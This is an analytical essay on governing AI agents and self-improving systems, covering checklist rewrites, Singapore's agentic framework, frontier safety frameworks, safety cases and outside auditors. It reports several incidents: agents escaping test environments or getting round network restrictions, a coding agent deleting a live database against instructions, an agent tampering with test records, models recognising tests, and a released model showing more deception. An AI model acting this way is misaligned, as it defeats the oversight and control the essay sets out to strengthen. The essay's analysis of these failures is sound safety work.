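Repeated attempts can also let an inadequate version pass the test. A version that finds only 90% of cases has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trained 20 such versions and tested each on a fresh set of patients, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter with each one. This matters even more for a system that generates its own new versions, because it could produce 20 in a night.

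The 90% limit is fixed, so a series of small declines can't add up unnoticed. A change to the purpose, such as reading children's X-rays, would fall outside the plan and need new approval.

The third condition can block an improvement, but CERRE's example of four linked hospital systems shows why it may be needed. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward alarms. A fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds. The vendor of the first system retrains it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other vendors validated their systems on the old scores, so the ward alarms may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. A limit on how far the scores may shift would catch some of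 these problems. Someone also has to test the four systems together, and CERRE notes that responsibility for the combination is unclear.

### Where the method fails for a general agent

Suppose a company wants the same kind of approval for an office agent that can find, install and write its own tools. The company would first need to describe the changes. It could submit a short list of permitted tools, but an agent restricted to that list could no longer acquire tools freely. An entry such as "any tool useful for the task" would preserve that freedom but wouldn't describe which tools the agent might add.

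Testing every combination of tools is impractical. An agent with 20 tools that takes five steps can use them in 3.2 million different sequences, and one more tool adds nearly 900,000. Most of these sequences would be pointless, and testers can group similar ones together, but to do that safely they have to know which differences matter. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through flaws nobody had known about, so no list of expected behaviour would have included that route.

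The harms an office agent could cause are as hard to list as the ways it could change. It might offend a customer, reveal a secret, break a contract or do something nobody has thought of, and no single score covers all of these. With the classifier, by contrast, doctors can count the cases of pneumonia it misses.

| What the method needs | Fenced drone | Retraining classifier | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
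| A list of permitted changes | Not needed | New training data of the same kind | Impossible without fixing the tools |
| A measure of harm | Distance to the fence | Missed cases and false alarms | None that covers most harms |
| A safe fallback | Brake | Keep the old version | Stopping may leave a job half done |
| A check the system can't alter | Separate monitor | Manufacturer's test set | Possible for some actions only |

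The drone's monitor is a partial solution, because it limits the controller's effects however the controller produces them. A company can limit some of an agent's actions in the same way. If the bank enforces a weekly limit of €2,000, the agent can't spend more than that through the account, whatever tools it acquires. Splitting one order into two doesn't avoid the limit, because the bank counts the total. Blocking access to all but a few internet addresses works in a similar way.

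Such limits work when the harm can only happen through a few kinds of action that a simple program can check. Email doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that may write to suppliers can show one supplier a rival's confidential quote without breaking any rule about whom it may contact. A monitor could prevent this only by interpreting the message, which probably requires another language model. The company would then rely on a second complex component that it can't fully verify, which is what run-time assurance was meant to avoid. A backup also can't retrieve the message once it has been sent.

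The AI Act faces the same difficulty. A company that builds an agent to sift CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system, according to Data Protection Report. The Act is harder to apply when an agent takes on such work without being asked. For example, a general office agent told to cut overtime costs might start scoring employees' performance, a high-risk purpose that nobody at the company chose. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case because the rule presupposes that someone made a decision. A general-purpose system also has no initial conformity assessment to compare its later behaviour with.

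Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This stops a company from avoiding the rules by dividing the work among several agents, but the company would still have to notice the purpose before it could assess the system.

Defenders of general agents can reply that society approves people without listing everything they might do. A newly qualified doctor gets a licence after examinations and supervised practice, and can lose it later. The comparison is fair, and some agents might earn wider permissions in the same way. But a doctor's examination is informative partly because she will be much the same person next week, and she also has a career to lose. An agent that has rewritten its instructions since its examination offers neither assurance, and a vendor may run thousands of copies with the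 same fault.

### Should such agents wait?

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that developers should not build highly capable agents that plan over long periods until someone can show that they are safe. They think safety tests can't settle the question. A test that gives such an agent a real chance to do harm is itself dangerous, and a test that doesn't is uninformative because the agent may recognise this and behave well until it has a better opportunity. They therefore want governments to prevent developers from building sufficiently dangerous agents of this kind and to track the resources needed to make them.

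Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. Their highest level of autonomy covers systems that can write and run new code without human constraint. The self-editing maintenance agent is close to that level, although limits on its permissions would keep it below.

The argument from testing is stronger against very capable systems than against ordinary ones, and evaluation awareness and the incidents of 2026 give it some support. But a purchasing agent with a small budget can be tested at little risk, and its mistakes mostly cost little. A ban that covered it would prevent a lot of useful work for little added safety. A ban limited to dangerous agents would still depend on tests to identify them. Developers in countries without such a ban could also continue.

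A graded restriction avoids some of these problems. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend a framework for agents modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and car safety, which requires much stronger evidence for a component whose failure could kill people than for one whose failure is a nuisance. They present this as a goal, and find that all four engineering fields they surveyed still lack standard tests of trustworthiness and sufficient monitoring during operation.

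A company doesn't have to wait for that framework to apply the principle. It can start an agent with a short list of tested tools and enforce that list outside the agent. Any new tool, including one the agent has written, stays blocked until engineers have tested it with the existing ones and set a limit on the damage it could do. This will make the agent slower and less general. A tool that only reads public web pages might need an afternoon of testing, while one that can send money or delete records might need weeks. If nobody can say what a tool's worst effect would be, the company has no basis for approving it.

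## Can the checklist be rewritten for agents and self-improving systems?

The checklist itself could include limits on tools and rules about retesting. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance*, the August 2026 preprint that looks back on the SHAPES healthcare pilots, is the most direct attempt to work out what such a checklist would need. It separates the parts of ALTAI that would still work for far more capable systems from those that need additions.

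### What the preprint keeps and what it adds

Three parts of the checklist still apply to agents and self-improving systems. Organisations will still need to record their decisions and risks throughout a system's life, assign people to oversee it, and have a way to involve those it affects. Three other parts won't work for these systems, because a one-time assessment becomes outdated as a system keeps changing, a team's own report of robustness can't replace tests, and questions about a single system miss what happens when several interact.

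This division mostly fits the evidence from other studies, but it is too optimistic about oversight. The preprint says that the details of oversight may change but the principle remains essential. However, oversight usually fails in the details. For example, a company with 30,000 agents can name a person responsible for each one and still have nobody with time to check what the agents do.

*From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* proposes a four-layer scheme called "ALTAI+" to fill the gaps. The bottom layer is self-assessment, the second is continuous monitoring and technical testing, and the third is independent oversight and audit. The top layer is coordination between organisations or countries, partly to weaken incentives that favour speed over safety.

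The preprint also contains an earlier four-item version with important differences. In it, teams attach evidence such as test reports and incident logs to their answers on high-risk requirements, and they keep the assessment up to date in a machine-readable form. Independent reviewers examine more capable systems, and the assessment covers data exchange between organisations.

The earlier version is more useful because it changes what a team has to write down. A hospital can attach a test report to an answer, but it can do little about competition between leading AI developers. The point about software comes from experience, since the SHAPES researchers had difficulty moving ALTAI's results into other analysis programs. If a company reassessed an agent every week, comparing 52 sets of answers a year by hand would hardly be practical.

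Neither version is ready to use, because neither sets a threshold, names a change that would trigger a new assessment, or defines how capable a system must be before outsiders review it. The evidence behind them is also thin, since the preprint isn't peer-reviewed and the SHAPES pilots covered only narrow health tools. The preprint's conclusions about superintelligence are therefore extrapolations, and it labels them interpretive.

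The paper also needed more careful editing. It discloses that Microsoft's Copilot helped structure and polish the text, and one sentence still begins "Your internal material notes", as a chatbot's draft might. This is a reason to check its claims about the pilots against the original 2023 study, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The most serious gap is in a table that lists how advanced AI would strain ALTAI's requirements and what extensions they would need. According to its caption, the table covers all seven requirements, but it has only six rows. The missing one is human agency and oversight, which systems that act alone affect most. The omission is probably a slip, because the text does discuss oversight. But the only extension suggested there is that oversight might expand to include regulators and international bodies, neither of which could act in time to stop a purchasing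 agent from paying the wrong supplier.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Four questions help compare ALTAI+ with frameworks written specifically for agents: what limits each sets on permissions, which changes trigger a reassessment, what evidence must support an answer, and who checks it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has the most detailed answers. The government launched the framework in January 2026 and described it as the first in the world to give companies comprehensive guidance on deploying agents responsibly, according to the digital ministry (MDDI) statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their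 agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The best part of IMDA's guidance is its advice on permissions. An agent should have its own identity and only the access its task requires, and users shouldn't be able to grant it more access than they have themselves. Permissions should generally expire after a set time or session. IMDA also prefers enforcing limits in software to stating them in a prompt. Qi and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a live database, erasing the records of more than a thousand users, during a freeze on code changes and despite instructions to get a person's approval first. The agent could not have done this if its account had lacked permission to delete the database.

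One of IMDA's company case studies shows how to set such limits. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The method is sensible, but the scores still depend on judgment. Dayos puts access requests in the fully reversible group, although withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo what they have already read.

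Other case studies follow the advice more loosely. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents around the clock on a system designed to have as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with giving each agent the minimum. Tencent's coding assistant needs new permission to edit files in each session. Shell commands can do far more damage, yet a user's approval of one is permanent for that project or command. Tencent partly makes up for this by asking again when a command looks suspicious.

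IMDA suggests triggers for reassessment, such as a new model, a modified tool, a different business setting, worse performance or a change in the law. Small changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. This is much more specific than ALTAI's question about review, but a lighter review of prompt changes is risky for an agent that writes its own instructions. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested became much less safe because of notes it had written itself. IMDA's framework doesn't cover agents that change their own code or weights, so a company with such an agent would have to add triggers for those changes.

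It also calls for better evidence than a ticked box. Before release, teams should test the agent's whole workflow repeatedly, in conditions close to real use. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises them to attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the restrictions block them. To check human oversight, teams can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes.

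If reviewers override 1% of actions, they may be approving almost everything without looking, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would help distinguish the two. The framework sets no pass marks, so each company decides what counts as too few overrides or too quick a review.

In most cases the company also checks its own work. An exception is City Developments Limited, a property company that had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent leaked data between departments. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas. It asked indirect questions, such as asking as a property user about a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. This test is far more informative than a statement that access controls exist, although the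 company chose which risk to test first.

None of the case studies measures whether the framework reduced failures. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports that its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but neither company gives an error rate. IMDA also invites companies to submit deployments that demonstrate the framework, so it is unlikely to hear about failures. Dayos may already have better evidence, because it audits a sample of its automated requests every two weeks. It could presumably publish how many were wrong and whether that number has fallen.

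### Controls that the agent could rewrite

The University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agents in February 2026. Its six authors include Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to dangers such as agents undermining oversight, copying themselves or colluding with each other.

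Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the profile with identifying real risks but objects that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address", because the profile builds on methods designed for single models. The profile acknowledges this tension.

The objection is strong against any control the agent can edit but weaker against a stop switch on a separate machine. A rewritten checklist should therefore have teams record where each control runs and who or what can change it.

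NIST has a general framework and a profile for generative AI, and it has also started an initiative on standards for agents. These help organisations structure their risk work and assign responsibility, but they don't supply rules that a program could enforce while an agent is running. Each organisation still has to turn the guidance into specific limits.

### Testing whole sequences of actions

A company can check each of an agent's actions and still miss the harm they do together. Suppose an office agent copies a customer list into a working folder, then an hour later shares the folder with a supplier who needs a drawing from it. Each action is permitted, so a reviewer who sees only one at a time might approve both, even though together they give the supplier the customer list.

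Qi and colleagues propose testing agents on complete tasks and recording every tool call, intermediate state and recovery from error. They score five properties separately: reliability, robustness to attack, respect for permissions, fair and non-manipulative conduct, and orderly operation when resources run short or tools fail. A company can then see that one agent resists attacks better while another treats people more fairly, a difference that a single average would hide.

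Within each property, the score is a weighted average:

score = Σ w(s) m(a, s) / Σ w(s)

Here m(a, s) is how well agent a did in scenario s, and w(s) is the weight of that scenario, which reflects how common it is in real use and how serious a failure would be. Suppose an agent passes 98 routine scenarios and fails two that involve payments. With equal weights it scores 98%. If each payment scenario counts 25 times as much as a routine one, the score drops to 66%. Because the choice of weights can change the result this much, a company should fix them before it sees any scores.

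Qi and colleagues tried the method on one agent in 24 scenarios. After they fixed the weaknesses they found, its violation rate fell from 16.7% to 4.2%, and it wrongly refused no more legitimate requests than before. That is a drop from four violations to one, so chance could explain much of the difference. Their test on 13 other systems is more convincing, because the same fixes improved every one. It shows that the fixes carry over between models in simulated tasks, but not that they prevent incidents in real use.

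The Singapore government and Google ran a more practical trial with agents that operate a computer much as a person would. IMDA reports that an agent meant to help citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its step-by-step record sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had, which gave the testers a specific error to correct. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so testers should treat such records as clues.

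| Question | ALTAI+ | Singapore's framework | Qi and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits permissions? | Nothing specific | Minimum access, preferably enforced by software | They test whether the agent respects its limits |
| What triggers reassessment? | Assessment is continuous, with no specific triggers | Changes in model, tools, setting, performance or law | Each round of fixes |
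| What evidence supports an answer? | Tests, monitoring records and incident logs | Workflow tests, override rates and logs | Records of complete tasks, weighted by risk |
| Who checks? | The organisation, plus independent reviewers for more capable systems | Mostly the organisation | Whoever runs the tests, using public code |

### Two questions rewritten

These ideas can be added to ALTAI without replacing it. A rewritten question would specify a measurement, a threshold, the conditions under which the answer expires, and the person responsible. It also needs to specify what happens when the answer expires, because expiry has no effect if the agent keeps operating as before.

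The table applies this to two of ALTAI's questions, one for the purchasing agent and one for the self-editing maintenance agent. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would set them according to the damage each agent could do.

| | Stopping the purchasing agent | Reviewing the maintenance agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI's question | Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation? | Is there a mechanism for deciding when a change calls for a new review? |
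| Rewritten question | How quickly can staff halt the agent, and what happens to unfinished orders? | How many harmful edits does the review stop before they go live? |
| Measurement | Time from the alarm to the agent's last outgoing order or email, in 59 drills on a test copy and one on the live system | Results for 59 harmful edits that engineers plant among the agent's own |
| Threshold | Under two minutes every time, with every unfinished order accounted for | The review stops all 59 |
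| Expiry | A new tool, a new model, a higher spending limit, or 90 days | A new model, any change to the review process, or 30 days |
| Responsible person | The head of purchasing, by name, with a named deputy for nights | A named engineer who can block any edit |
| If the agent fails or the answer expires | It may draft orders but not send them | It may propose edits but not install them |

The figure of 59 comes from a standard calculation. To be 95% confident that a control fails less often than some rate f, a company needs this many tests without a failure:

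n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

Rounded up, n is 59 for a failure rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Staff could automate most of the drills, but at least one should involve the people who would be on duty, because the drills also measure how long they take to decide. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff could have stopped the test but decided to let it continue.

### What the rewriting repairs

The assessors of the Norwegian shopping recommender had to guess, and the new wording makes guessing harder. A team that has run no drills has no number to enter, and two assessors who read the same drill log should reach the same result. They may still disagree about whether two minutes is fast enough, but it will be clear what they disagree about.

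It also keeps the answer about review useful for longer, because the question measures the process that holds back the agent's edits rather than each night's version of the agent. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the answer expires immediately, and the agent loses permission to install edits until engineers have tested the review again. Software outside the agent should enforce this, because a busy manager could forget to.

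### What it cannot repair

Engineers can plant only the harmful edits they have thought of, so a perfect result is weak evidence about new kinds. An agent might also learn to recognise planted edits, or it might tamper with the records, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Engineers therefore have to vary the planted edits and keep the results out of the agent's reach.

The threshold also remains a judgment about acceptable harm. An agent that places one order an hour will probably do little damage in two minutes, but one that sends 50 emails a minute could send 100 before it stops. A company that chooses its own thresholds can make almost any system pass, so an outsider would have to ask why it chose two minutes instead of ten seconds.

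Some of ALTAI's questions have no obvious numerical answer. Fairness involves value judgments, and effects on work or democracy may take years to appear and have many causes. If only numerical answers counted, teams might neglect these questions.

Rewriting also makes the checklist somewhat less flexible. The SHAPES preprint lists flexibility as one of ALTAI's strengths because very different pilots could use the same questions. A small clinic with one image classifier doesn't need 59 drills. It could keep the original wording as a prompt for discussion and use the measured version only for a system that can act without approval or change itself.

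The time required is another reason to renew only some answers each night. If all 69 answers expired with every nightly edit and each took 20 minutes to renew, renewals would take about 8,400 hours a year, or roughly five full-time jobs. Renewing only the answers to the six questions that deal most directly with autonomy and learning would take about 730 hours, less than half of one job. Most of the other answers could stay valid until the system's purpose, data or owner changed.

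## What do capability thresholds, safety cases and outside auditors add?

Even a well-rewritten checklist contains the same questions for a model that can only draft emails as for one that can hack a bank. The companies that build the most capable models also use frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous levels of capability to required safeguards. The requirements become stricter as a model becomes more capable, so the developer has to measure its capabilities first.

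### How a frontier safety framework works

OpenAI's policy and its model Astra illustrate the four steps:

1. Name the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. Set thresholds. Each area has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.
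3. Test the model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. After more tests, it placed Astra at that level on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
4. Apply the safeguards. A model at High needs them before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The fourth step was incomplete when OpenAI needed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The policy required the company to halt development until it had done so. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote stricter rules for isolating and monitoring Astra, let the work that met them continue, and kept much of the rest paused. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after declaring the model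 Critical. The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but OpenAI wrote the requirements when the model that had to meet them was already finished.

All of ALTAI's questions would apply to the hospital's pneumonia classifier, but almost none of a frontier framework's requirements would. The reverse is true of Astra, because ALTAI has no question about what a system could attack. Frameworks also leave out most of what ALTAI covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, so a model that treats job applicants unfairly could meet every requirement in it.

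Both tools usually let the developer judge its own result. In a framework, the developer also writes the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its policy. Outsiders may not know who applies the rules. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

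Developers can be candid about their own lapses, but they also judge how serious those lapses are. Anthropic (2026) lists several from its policy's first year, including one round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Both decisions may have been right, but the company that missed the deadline also relaxed it. Anthropic also set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bug bounty. It ran the comparison itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal.

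### When does AI speed up AI research too much?

The thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research matter most for self-improving systems. In Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a model crosses its threshold either if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its previous rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

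"Twice the rate" is a demanding standard. If more computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, effective progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research work doesn't show whether the company is near this threshold, because that share doesn't measure speed.

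OpenAI's Critical level also has two routes: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second route would trigger far too late. If OpenAI waited seven months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, almost three years of progress at the old pace would already have happened. At Anthropic's twofold rate, the same wait would allow 14 months' worth. The first route might trigger earlier, but the critique's complaint about measurement also applies to it, since OpenAI would have to decide what counts as outperforming a research scientist.

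The critique proposes that developers halt when a model reaches two months on METR's time-horizon measure, and that an independent body do the measuring. Independent measurement would be a clear improvement, because self-improvement was the only tracked area in GPT-5.5's system card that no outside evaluator had tested. The two-month threshold is less practical, because METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable and nobody could currently tell whether a model had reached it.

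Anthropic has a similar problem. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Its current policy includes a warning, absent from every checklist in this field, that by the time a model can automate research, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and developers will have to consider whether those systems manipulated it.

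### Did developers stop when it cost them something?

Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

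Anthropic argues that risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic says it would follow the stricter recommendations if it were confident that its competitors were doing so. But the company admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It gave up a firm promise in preparation for a possible problem, and outsiders now have less to hold it to. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

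The same year also produced the clearest cases of developers slowing down voluntarily:

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber abilities |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got round network restrictions |
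| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and acting beyond what users had authorised |
| Anthropic, November | Six weeks' delay to the first stage of training new models | No particular incident |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures. The extra monitoring continues to use about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitors. The 11-day figure comes from IThome, a Chinese technology site that summarised a later OpenAI post. Anthropic will review its delay in January and extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

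These decisions suggest that developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed. They are weaker evidence that frameworks work, because only the August pause had much to do with a capability threshold. An escape prompted the September pause. OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, the company's head of safety systems said in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. Safety and commercial interest both favored pulling the model, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do with an unsafe model that customers wanted.

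The developers also decided when each pause would end. An 11-day pause may have been long enough to fix a network fault, but nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to judge whether it was.

### How do outsiders grade the frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Independent experts gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

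Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among its outside testers. Readers can check whether those tests took place, but the answer gives little detail about how much access each tester had.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 52%, so developers could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other. The policies often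 lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a capability level at which development would pause.

Both gradings predate the 2026 rewrites, and neither measures how safe a model is. A company might fully follow a policy that scored 35% or ignore one that scored higher. The Future of Life Institute's two highest-graded companies were both central to the 2026 incidents. This doesn't show that the grades were wrong, because those companies also build some of the most capable models and published what had happened.

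### What is a safety case?

A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer needs safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards are good enough for a particular system in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have required safety cases for decades. An organisation can complete a checklist by answering someone else's questions one at a time, but to make a safety case it has to explain how the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe.

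Suppose a developer wants to train a coding model on thousands of tasks overnight. Part of the case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not reach the internet during training |
| Argument | The only routes out are the network and the shared software services. The network has no outside connection, and the model can't change the services' settings |
| Evidence | A dated map of every connection; 300 attempts to escape by the developer's strongest existing model, all unsuccessful; a drill in which staff stopped a run in under a minute |
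| Expiry | A more capable model, any change to the network or services, an unexplained alert, or 30 days |

The argument is the most useful row because a critic can try to disprove it. If an engineer finds a third route out, such as a maintenance account, the claim fails no matter how many tests the model passed. The checklist question "Is the environment isolated?" doesn't give the engineer such a specific claim to disprove.

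*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the simplest, but it weakens each time a self-improving system becomes more capable. The developer then needs evidence that the controls work, and later that the model is trustworthy, which is much harder to test if the model recognises the tests. The last argument relies on one AI system's judgement of another, so the developer must also show that the adviser can be trusted.

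#### Cases that stay up to date

A safety case goes out of date for the same reasons as a checklist. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking each claim to measurements from the running system, so that software can warn the developer when a measurement no longer supports the claim. In the example, the software would flag the argument that there are only two routes out if a new network connection were discovered. This is a considerable advantage over an annual review, but software can monitor only what someone has connected to it, and a person still has to decide whether the argument holds.

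#### Cases before training

OpenAI has proposed making the safety case before the riskiest part of training begins. Its guidelines of 29 September 2026 cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. They recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and setting limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

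OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had also introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Writing the safety case before training makes sense, since the incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing. But a case written that early can't include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on containment and on evidence from smaller or earlier models, which may behave differently. OpenAI's August plan for smaller training runs before its largest one would supply some of that evidence.

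### Can a developer write a good case for an unsafe system?

A developer writing a safety case has every reason to look only for evidence that its system is safe, and a skilled team can make a convincing case for an unsafe one. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case the year before, and an independent adviser had signed it off. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

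Some flaws are hard to notice even in an honest case. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose that each of two layers fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together in only 0.01% of cases. But some causes, such as a wrong setting that both layers depend on, disable both at once. A standard formula from reliability engineering allows for this:

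P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safety layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If 10% of the failures have a common cause, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. A safety case could therefore report accurate tests of each layer and still be badly wrong about how often both fail. An AI system that looks for weaknesses may also deliberately find the common cause, which would make an average failure rate too optimistic.

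Defenders of safety cases can reply that these are reasons to write them better. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of proving its absence. A developer could follow this advice by paying a second team to write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, and publishing both cases.

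The reply works if someone reads the safety case critically. The adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was formally independent and still approved it, so outside approval adds little unless the reviewer has the time and access to examine the case and the freedom to reject it.

### Who checks from outside?

#### European and state law

These measures have their strongest legal basis in the EU. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it must identify serious risks, set acceptable risk levels, and report to the Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the EU market. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. The evaluators may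 need versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code is a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Those duties also apply to companies that don't sign, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them.

The developer still chooses the evaluator, and small updates could add up unnoticed here too if each model counts as similar to the last.

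California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois has an audit law, and its value will depend largely on who picks the auditors and how much they are allowed to see.

#### Embedded evaluators

Companies have also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with some of its staff's access. The terms have changed quickly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked through a remote connection under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access close to that of its own risk staff. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that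 customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

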